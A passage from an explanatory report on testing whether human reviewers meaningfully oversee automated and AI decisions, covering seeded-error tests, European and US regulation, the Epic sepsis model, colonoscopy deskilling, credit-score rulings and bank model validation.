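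European data protection law still gives organisations a reason to watch the override rate. Data Protection Report (2019) summarises the ICO's view that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. Setting a minimum override rate would make matters worse, since reviewers could meet it by rejecting outputs at random. The Dutch authority more sensibly calls the rate a "starting point" for further investigation. If one officer overrides 1 percent of outputs and colleagues with similar cases override 6 percent, the organisation should test all of them with the same seeded errors. The authority also warns that monitoring can make people less willing to question an algorithm, so the organisation should explain beforehand what it will do with the results.

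### The European checklist of May 2026

In May 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which EU institutions can use to assess their own oversight. Most of its roughly 40 items concern whether the organisation has put something in place. The table groups the main items by what a tick would establish.

| Item | What it establishes |
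|---|---|
| Regular "red team" anomaly injections, recording accuracy and speed | Tests understanding, through seeded errors |
| Periodic tests of operators without the system | Tests the unaided baseline |
| Error detection rate as a performance indicator | Tests understanding if the organisation knows how many errors there were |
| Audit of sampled logs, for example 10 percent | Tests understanding only if auditors work out the right answers |
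| Agreement rates between operators | Consistency, though two people can agree on a wrong answer |
| Average reaction time | Can expose checks too quick to be real |
| Override frequency and a record of every override | Activity |
| Training on limits, bias and known failures | Activity, unless somebody scores the exercises |
| Written roles, qualifications, workload limits and authority to stop the system | Conditions that oversight needs |

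The first two items are the valuable ones, so an institution short of time should start with them. The checklist allows the injections only where they do not harm operators' performance or affect individuals. This condition is right, but a reluctant manager could use it as an excuse never to run the injections. Using old cases in a separate session would meet the condition.

No item mentions false overrides, so an institution that adopted the error detection rate as its main indicator would give the highest score to an operator who rejected everything. The document sets no pass marks and states that it is not a formal compliance tool. An institution could satisfy nearly every item and still have reviewers who miss half the errors, but it would at least have the logs, workload limits and authority to act once a test revealed the problem.

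### What auditors can establish

Testing is harder for an outside auditor than for the organisation itself. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between checklists and experiments. With a checklist, an auditor can quickly confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have heard about automation bias. An experiment that observes how staff handle known errors would show whether oversight is effective, but it takes money and people trained in psychology or user research. The results may not apply to another office or system.

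The AI Act does not specify a catch rate, so an auditor who ran the experiment would not know what result to require. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", because an organisation can always argue afterwards that its arrangement was the best possible. Small companies worry because they can't tell whether they have done enough.

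British guidance has a similar gap. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, calls on organisations to log overrides with reasons, train reviewers, and document sample sizes and target accuracy rates. It lists mystery shopping, in which the organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information, only as an option to consider. The recruitment findings illustrate the result. Most employers believed their managers exercised real judgement but could not consistently demonstrate how they had reduced the risk of managers relying too heavily on the scores.

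The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, faced the same difficulty over software that selects cases. In its response to the Dutch Data Protection Authority, it lists the regulator's concern that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax authority had not yet been able to show that it did. These are very different failings, but an outsider who has only paperwork can't tell which one occurred.

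Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods by adding an experiment where a checklist leaves doubt. For decisions that can ruin someone's life, requiring the experiment from the start makes more sense. The deployer could run it and give the auditor the number of errors of each kind, the catch rate, the false override rate, the date and the system version. The auditor should choose the cases, or at least draw them from a library that the deployer's managers haven't seen. Otherwise a deployer under pressure will be tempted to plant errors that are too easy to catch.

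### When to test again

A test result describes how particular people used one version of a system on one mix of cases. The European checklist calls for a review of oversight whenever the system changes. The deployer should then repeat the seeded-error test with errors that the update introduced. It should also retest when new staff join, a new type of case appears, or the time allowed per case is cut.

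Drift is harder to deal with because nobody announces it. Gan and Gan recommend regularly scoring the system itself on new cases from current work that experts have judged independently. If its d′ has fallen, the system has become less accurate even though it seems to be running normally, and the reviewers' old results no longer show how many errors get through. A rise in complaints or successful appeals is a cruder sign of drift.

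The remaining trigger is a long period without unaided practice. Skills fade with disuse, and the strongest sign of this in work with AI comes from colonoscopy. When working without AI, doctors found fewer growths after their clinics had introduced it than before. Gan and Gan describe how American nuclear regulators deal with this risk. To stay active, a reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. All operators also take an annual test. Gan and Gan propose the same three elements for people who check AI: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum.

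Retesting one person every month would mostly measure luck. Even with 100 wrong and 100 right cases, the standard error of d′ in Gan and Gan's example is about 0.25, which is too large to detect the skill a person loses in a short period. Pooling a team's results or waiting longer between tests makes a decline easier to detect.

The pass mark also has to allow for the time retraining takes. In Gan and Gan's illustration, people lose 10 percent of their capability each period, and training that begins when the AI fails doesn't help until four periods later. To meet the job's minimum until then, they must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37, times the capability the job requires. If the pass mark is set at the minimum, a reviewer who only just meets it on the day the AI fails will be below standard one period later, three periods before the training helps.

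## Medicine

In medicine an uncaught error can kill, but clinicians often have minutes or days to check an output before they act on it. Breast screening shows how hospitals can benefit from using that time well. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The software scored each mammogram for risk, so clinics could assign one radiologist to most of them and two to the riskiest. With AI support, radiologists did 44 percent less reading and found cancer in 6.4 of every 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

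The MASAI result is consistent with the mammography experiment in which wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists. MASAI measured performance across the ordinary mix of AI outputs, most of which were right. A hospital can find more cancers overall while its radiologists still do badly on the cases the AI gets wrong.

Few tools have been through a trial like this. For the rest, hospitals rely on what a regulator has checked, what the developer discloses and what the hospitals find out themselves.

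### The American test for decision software

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, unless it meets four criteria that Congress set in 2016:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or published studies.
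- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so not rely primarily on the software.

The head-scan software is a device because it analyses images, however well it explains itself. For a tool that works from a patient's notes, whether it counts as a device depends largely on whether the clinician can review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, recommends how developers can meet that criterion, though they can choose another way to meet the law. They should state who the software is for, which patients it suits, and what inputs it needs and of what quality. They should also describe in plain language the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation, including any groups for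 whom performance varies widely or is untested. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and point out missing or corrupted data. The most useful information should come first, to avoid overload.

One of the FDA's examples is a tool that uses a patient's record to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and clearly identified its users and purpose. The FDA would still regulate it as a device because clinicians deciding whether its advice suits a patient can't see which parts of the record it used, whether the developer tested it on data independent of the training data, or which variables mattered most for that patient.

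Software for urgent decisions fails the test automatically. The FDA reasons that a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack may escape regulation, but software that predicts an attack within 24 hours is regulated as a device, as is an alarm for stroke or sepsis. According to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, the agency has still not defined "time-critical". The developer of a tool that predicts deterioration over three days therefore can't be sure whether the term applies.

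Under the guidance, the FDA won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. But a single recommendation leaves a clinician nothing to compare it with, so the quality of the supporting information matters more.

It makes sense to regulate software more strictly when users can't check it. But a tool can pass the test even if clinicians don't review the information it gives them. The FDA says that developers may sometimes need usability testing, but it doesn't ask them to show that clinicians catch wrong recommendations. Another of the FDA's examples, a tool that ranks depression treatments, fails the test because it doesn't supply the full reports of the studies it relies on or identify the studies that best match the patient. Even if the developer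 fixed both faults, a busy psychiatrist would still seldom open the reports. In the antidepressant experiment described earlier, clinicians followed bad advice even when the reasons took seconds to read.

A nurse who hears a sepsis alarm has the same few minutes to respond whether or not the FDA has examined the evidence for it as a medical device. Much therefore depends on the people who decided beforehand to turn the alarm on and chose its wards and threshold.

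The FDA is still working out how to treat generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use the technology (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the FDA's proposal to assess risk by how independently a device acts and how much a wrong output would matter. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the idea but wants refinements.

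### The labels on health-record tools

Hospitals often get predictive tools as part of their electronic health record software. The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies that software. Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* reported that the government, in announcing an earlier rule, said certified products supported more than 96 percent of American hospitals.

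Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool has had to offer users 31 "source attributes", including who built and funded the tool, which patients it is for, its training data, its known risks, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users had to be able to reach a plain-language version on the screen or through a link. The California Attorney General (2026) compared this information to a nutrition label.

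ONC finalised a rule called HTI-5 on 26 October 2026 that will end these duties by removing the labels and the requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools. According to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a Government Accountability Office report to Congress, the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for a few provisions that take effect on 1 January 2027.

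Nonalgorithmic's essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives ONC's reasons for the change: clinicians rarely opened the labels while treating patients, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Most of the public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters objected that the labels were mainly for the committees that choose, buy and monitor software. That objection is convincing, because a manager approving a tool needs to know which patients the provider tested it on, however rarely clinicians open the label.

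The FDA's guidance partly fills the gap, because a developer that wants to stay outside the device rules still has a reason to disclose its data and validation results. But developers usually judge for themselves whether they fall outside those rules, and no certifier will check the disclosure. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into the purchase contract and ask for them again at every update. A large hospital group can insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept what its supplier offers.

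### What happened with the Epic sepsis model

Even a complete label can mislead if its figures don't hold at the hospital using the model. The best-known case concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis needs urgent treatment, but its early signs are vague. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record software, offered a model that calculated a sepsis score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

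Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the results were:

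| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, and doctors had already spotted many of those cases. Only 183 of the flagged patients, or about one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. A ward nurse could have learned from these figures that the absence of an alert meant little, which nobody could have worked out from an AUC of 0.8.

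Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, as it expected customers to do before use. The lack of tuning may explain some of the false alarms, but changing the alert threshold can't change the AUC. The definition of sepsis and the timing of the scores probably matter more. The Michigan researchers counted only scores from before the patient met their criteria for sepsis. Also counting scores calculated after doctors had begun to act makes the model look much better, because one of its inputs was whether doctors had ordered antibiotics.

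Later research supports this explanation. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Fahad Kamran and colleagues found that the model's AUC fell to about 0.5 when they excluded predictions made after clinicians had apparently recognised the illness. Performance also differs between hospitals. In *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2023), Patrick Lyons and colleagues found AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73 across nine hospitals in one network.

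In 2022 Epic overhauled the model. The news site STAT reported that the company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients before use. Even a model without a good AUC can help if someone has the job of responding to its warnings. At a hospital in Cleveland, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to have the original model's warnings shown to staff or hidden. Showing the warnings to doctors and pharmacists cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours (*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, 2022).

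A single headline figure can also hide differences within one product. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026) describes software that guides untrained users through a heart ultrasound. Eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used it on 240 patients. Experts judged 98.8 percent of the scans good enough to assess the left side of the heart, but only 57.5 percent good enough to assess the size of the large vein that enters the heart.

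### Testing on the hospital's own patients

A hospital can find out how a tool performs locally by running it silently, so that it scores patients but staff don't see the scores. The safety team then compares the scores with what happened to the patients. The team should use a definition of the illness that the hospital's own doctors accept, and count an alert only if it came before anyone started treatment.

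A hospital that admits 20,000 people a year could collect enough data for the test in about three months. It needs about 340 sepsis cases to estimate, within five percentage points, the share that the model catches, if the true share is a third. If 7 percent of patients develop sepsis, as in Michigan, 340 cases would take about 4,900 admissions. A small hospital may need a year and would do better to pool its data with nearby hospitals that use the same software.

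Many US hospitals use predictive models without testing their accuracy on the hospital's own data. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) found, from a national survey, that 65 percent of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44 percent had tested them for bias.

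Staff don't see the alerts during a silent test, so it can't show how they will react to them. The hospital should therefore start with a few wards, test in a separate session whether staff catch planted errors, and expand only if they catch enough.

### A named safety officer

Someone has to be responsible for the results of these tests, and England has made this a formal role. The 2018 version of DCB0160, England's standard for organisations that deploy health software, requires a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician trained in risk management. The officer oversees a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, how likely and how serious it is, and what the hospital has done about it. A matching standard, DCB0129, covers manufacturers, so the hospital can ask for the supplier's log before it writes its own.

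For a sepsis alarm, one entry might read: "A nurse takes the absence of an alert as reassurance. In a local test, 67 percent of sepsis cases had no alert. As a control, nurses continue routine sepsis screening on every ward." Someone is responsible for the control, and it has a review date. Without such an entry, a manager looking for savings might cancel the routine screening because the hospital now has an AI.

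A clinician is better placed than a software engineer to judge whether a hazard is serious, but a clinician who serves as the officer also works for the organisation that bought the tool and may be reluctant to call the purchase a mistake. The hospital can reduce that pressure by letting the officer report to the board instead of to the manager who chose the software. Small hospitals can share an officer.

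### Watching each group of patients

The safety officer should calculate the share of missed cases separately by age, sex, ethnicity and ward. Dividing the cases this way soon leaves few in some groups. If a hospital treats 200 sepsis cases a year, a group that accounts for 10 percent of them has 20 cases. If the alarm catches a third of those, the 95 percent margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. The officer can combine data from several years or several hospitals, and can read the records of all the missed cases in the group without waiting for a statistically clear difference.

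The choice of outcome to predict matters even more. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined software that selected American patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so a hospital that monitored only cost predictions would have found nothing wrong. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Selecting by illness would have raised Black patients' share of those chosen for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

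Hospitals should also record what reviewers changed. *Nonalgorithmic* describes records from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, which raised the total to 84 percent. Without these records, nobody could have known how much the result depended on the reviewers. The AI wasn't necessarily wrong each time, because it may have left cases it couldn't settle to the clinicians.

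### Telling clinicians what has changed

Software in a hospital can change even if the hospital does nothing. Under a "predetermined change control plan", the FDA can agree to certain future updates in advance, and the device maker can then release them without a new application. As Elnaeem points out, performance can differ between versions, so departments should check the software's measurements again after an update.

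The safety officer then has to tell the people who use it, in terms they can act on. An invented notice might read:

> From Monday the sepsis alert appears at a score of 8 instead of 6. In our test this cut alerts by 40 percent, but the software missed 9 more of 120 patients with sepsis, most of them recovering from surgery. A surgical patient may have sepsis even if no alert appears.

The notice should appear where staff see the alert, because a nurse returning from two weeks' leave may never read the email.

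### When colonoscopists lost the AI

All these measures depend on clinicians still being able to recognise a wrong output, and a study of colonoscopy has raised doubts about whether they keep that ability. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the video as the doctor works. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes randomised trials in which AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent and from 20.3 to 29.1 percent.

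In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied how doctors who had worked with AI performed without it. Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021, then did some colonoscopies with it and some without, depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

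| | Colonoscopies | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's marks become less attentive without them.

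But nobody assigned doctors at random to be exposed to AI, so something else may have changed over the same winter. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, up from 795, and busier doctors may have hurried. The patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. The last row of the table makes another cause more plausible. If the doctors had lost some skill and nothing else had changed, the AI should have made up for much of the loss. Yet they found adenomas in a smaller share of patients with AI than they had earlier without it, although that difference could be chance. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures, and the study can't show whether the doctors would have regained it. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the result as a signal to investigate.

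Hospitals should still take it seriously, because a colonoscopist won't notice a growth the AI missed unless they search the rest of the picture as if the AI weren't there.

Regular colonoscopies without AI might preserve that habit, but doctors would miss some adenomas that AI would have helped them find. If a department does 8,000 colonoscopies a year, 800 of them without AI, and AI would have raised detection by 9 percentage points, this would affect about 72 patients a year. Many of those growths would never become cancer, but some might. The 800 procedures would also be too few to reveal a decline in skill quickly. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the unaided detection rate from 28 to 22 percent, the department needs about 810 unaided procedures in each period it compares. It could therefore measure that rate only about once a year, and would learn almost nothing about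 any individual doctor.

Testing doctors on recorded procedures takes fewer resources. Doctors can watch 50 short videos without AI marks, including some with growths that the AI missed, and point out any growths they see. This puts no patient at risk, and a department can repeat it every few months with new videos. It doesn't test how well a doctor moves the instrument to look behind folds in the bowel, so a supervisor should also observe some live procedures. A department that is about to buy the AI can run the first video test before installation to get a baseline for how well its doctors perform unaided.

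## Credit, hiring, welfare and courts

Decisions about loans, jobs, benefits and criminal sentences are often harder to check than a colonoscopy, where a second look at the video can prove that the doctor missed a growth. Two competent recruiters can disagree about the same applicant, and if the applicant is rejected, nobody finds out how well they would have done the job. There are also far more of these decisions than colonoscopies, and the person affected usually has a right to challenge them.

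That right means the official must be able to explain which facts decided the case and what would have changed the result. The official must also be able to reopen the case, weigh new evidence and reach a different answer. A benefits officer who can only tell a claimant "the system scored you 38" can't do either of these things.

People also can't challenge an AI decision they don't know about. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people often don't know AI is affecting their rights, and that gaps between regulators leave some of them without redress.

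### When European law counts a decision as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out three conditions for the article to apply: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a benefit or an online loan. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

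An organisation can't avoid the article by adding a person who approves everything. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 require meaningful rather than token involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. That person should also consider all the relevant data, so a recruiter who sees only a score probably wouldn't qualify.

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber about €825 million for unlawful automated decision-making. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the company's systems automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings could end a driver's access permanently. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR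 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists breaches of Article 22 and of the duty to inform people. Uber said it would appeal.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union extended the GDPR's article on automated decisions to some credit scores, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and the bank had made the decision. The court held that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, neither company would have owed her an explanation of the score, because the bank didn't know how it was calculated and SCHUFA hadn't refused the loan.

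A bank that buys scores should therefore find out how its officers use them. If officers refuse 990 of 1,000 applicants who score below the usual cut-off, the bank will find it hard to argue that the officers decided for themselves. The figure isn't conclusive, since all 990 might be unable to repay, but the bank would need case notes that show what else its officers considered.

### What an explanation has to contain

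A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with what the reasons must contain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it. The court suggested that a company could instead explain how much different personal data would have changed the result.

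For example, a lender could tell an applicant: "We refused the loan mainly because you have lived at your address for four months. If you had lived there for two years and everything else were the same, we would have approved it." The applicant can check this and might reply that the lender has the wrong moving date. An explanation can therefore be useful to the person affected even if it does little to help the reviewer notice an error, because that person knows facts the reviewer doesn't.

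Companies often cite trade secrets when they refuse to explain a decision. According to Rijo, the ruling requires a company that claims a secret to disclose it to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. In May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation. Deployers can prepare for such orders by signing purchase contracts that require suppliers to provide the deciding factors in each case. Punzi and colleagues warn that recruitment firms that build on another company's language model may not have this information. An explanation that the model writes afterwards does not necessarily describe how it scored the candidate.

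### Britain's looser rule and California's stricter reviewer

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions automatically for most purposes, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Under Article 22C, people have a right to information about such a decision, and they can give their side, demand human intervention and challenge the result. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement.

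These rights depend on Article 22A, which defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The regulator published draft guidance on the new articles, ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March and consulted on it until 29 May, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the regulator's work on 30 September, as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced. In mid-November, the Commission's report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

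The regulator's recruitment findings suggest that many employers misjudge whether their hiring process counts as automated. The findings drew on more than 30 employers, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. According to a guide published by Chambers, such employers can either admit that the process is automated and provide the safeguards, or redesign it so that a person really decides.

California describes the reviewer more precisely. Its rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027 and cover lending, housing, education, employment and health care. A business falls under them if its technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To show that a person was involved, the business needs a reviewer who:

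- knows how to interpret and use the output to make the decision
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

The first item comes closest to requiring understanding. A landlord's agent would fail it by believing that a tenant score of 70 means a 70 percent chance of paying the rent, when it is a rank among applicants. But the rule doesn't require the business to show that its reviewers notice wrong scores, and neither do the European or British tests. An agent could interpret every score correctly and still accept one that is wrong because two people with the same name were mixed up.

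All three laws also give organisations a reason to overstate what their reviewers do, because a decision with meaningful human involvement escapes the special rules. In Britain, an applicant rejected by software alone can demand human intervention under Article 22C, but one rejected by a manager who spent 30 seconds on the file may first have to prove that the review was not meaningful. Organisations could remove this incentive by offering everyone the same explanation and route of appeal, whoever made the decision. That would cost more, but they would no longer need to defend hurried reviews as meaningful.

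### What officials must find out about the tool

English public law may require more of officials than data protection law does. Public authorities have to take reasonable steps to obtain the information they need for a decision. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) argues that this duty of inquiry extends to the AI systems officials rely on.

The duty comes from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the autumn. Teachers were threatening not to cooperate, so the education secretary doubted that the council could do this in time. He ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan to abolish selection. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock asked whether he had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to find the answer.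 The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could select pupils without their help.

An official is in a similar position if they know that a fraud score exists but not whether it works for self-employed claimants. Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the authority should examine the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case, and should look harder the more it relies on the output. The law firm Browne Jacobson similarly warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain where the key inputs came from or how good they are.

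However, courts apply the duty leniently. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court explained that an authority largely decides for itself what to investigate. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that the existing test is adequate, because once an authority relies heavily on a system, information about the system's reliability becomes central to a rational decision. This reply works for an authority that never asked about reliability, but less well for one that asked the supplier and believed its marketing material, which a court might consider poor practice but not irrational.

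In 2020 the Court of Appeal found, under equality law, that South Wales Police had not done enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court accepted that the manufacturer might have commercial reasons for keeping its training data confidential, but held that this did not relieve the police of their own duty to check. A public body should therefore agree with the supplier on what it can inspect before it buys a system.

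The authority can do most of the inquiry just once, by testing the tool on its own old cases and giving every officer a page of results. For each new case, the officer then has to ask whether it resembles those the tool gets wrong, and record the answer. If a claimant's income comes from three short contracts and the tool was tested only on people with one employer, the note might read, "Score disregarded; income worked out from payslips."

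Eric Loomis, sentenced to six years in prison in Wisconsin, objected that he could not examine how COMPAS, a commercial risk score, had classed him as high-risk. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using the score, provided that it did not determine the sentence and that it came with written warnings. The warnings state, among other things, that the company keeps the calculation secret and that nobody had validated the score on Wisconsin's population. They give judges a reason to be cautious, but no figures to show whether the score is, for example, too high for young defendants or too low for older ones.

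The court also required judges to explain which other factors independently support the sentence. This is the better safeguard because a higher court can examine the reasons. But a judge who has already seen a "high risk" score can usually find supporting reasons, so it would be safer for judges to write theirs down before seeing the score.

### Effective challenge in banks

A loan officer can't test a credit model while deciding an application. Large American banks have a separate team test their models, following guidance on model risk that the Federal Reserve and another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued in 2011.

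The guidance called for validation by people who had not built the model and did not stand to gain from its use. They examined whether the theory and data behind it were sound, monitored it in use, and compared its predictions with outcomes. Suppose a model predicts that 80 of 2,000 borrowers in one group will default, and 130 do. If defaults are independent, chance would rarely add more than about 18 to the expected number, so something is wrong. The economy may have worsened for everyone, or the model may misjudge that group. The validators have to find out which, because a recession and a faulty variable require different responses.

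The guidance's central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective and informed people who can get the model changed. It depends on incentives to look for faults, the competence to find them, and enough influence to have them fixed. A validator whose bonus rises with the number of loans has the wrong incentive, and one who reports to the head of lending may lack influence even if the analysis is good. Sterz and colleagues later arrived at much the same conditions for human oversight in general.

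Regulators replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026. The new version keeps validation and effective challenge, but is aimed mainly at larger banks and leaves out generative AI and AI agents, so a bank that uses a language model to summarise applications has no model risk guidance written for that tool. It can still validate and challenge the tool by having someone outside the lending team compare 200 summaries with the original documents and count the omissions.

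Independent validation mainly protects the bank's money. A model can predict defaults accurately on average and still treat an applicant unfairly, for example by counting someone else's debts as theirs. American lenders must also give refused applicants the specific reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and an applicant who reads them may find a mistake that the validators could not see. The bank should send these corrections to the validation team, because several complaints about credit files that mix two people's records suggest a fault in the data supply.

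### Rewards and the discriminatory recommendation

The European Commission's experiment with hiring and lending staff shows how reviewers act when they know about a fault but have little reason to resist it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes how 528 people in Italy and Germany first added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose one person from each of 12 pairs of these "applicants". The professionals earned more if the person they hired had done more sums or the person they lent to had repaid more.

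A third of the professionals worked without AI. A third saw grades from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how much each characteristic, including gender, added to or subtracted from an applicant's grade.

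Despite the warning and the breakdown, people followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Professionals working alone had tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the discriminatory AI. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

But nobody followed either AI very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret this as aversion to algorithms more than automation bias. People overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, so giving reviewers more freedom may increase discrimination or reduce it.

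The experiment paid everyone for performance, so it can't show how much the money mattered. Follow-up interviews with only 13 volunteers suggest that participants saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for guidance on when to override and for feedback on how their decisions turned out. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. An employer could also give staff a rule, such as "If gender changes which applicant ranks first, disregard the grade and compare the interviews."

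### Harsh marks from a machine

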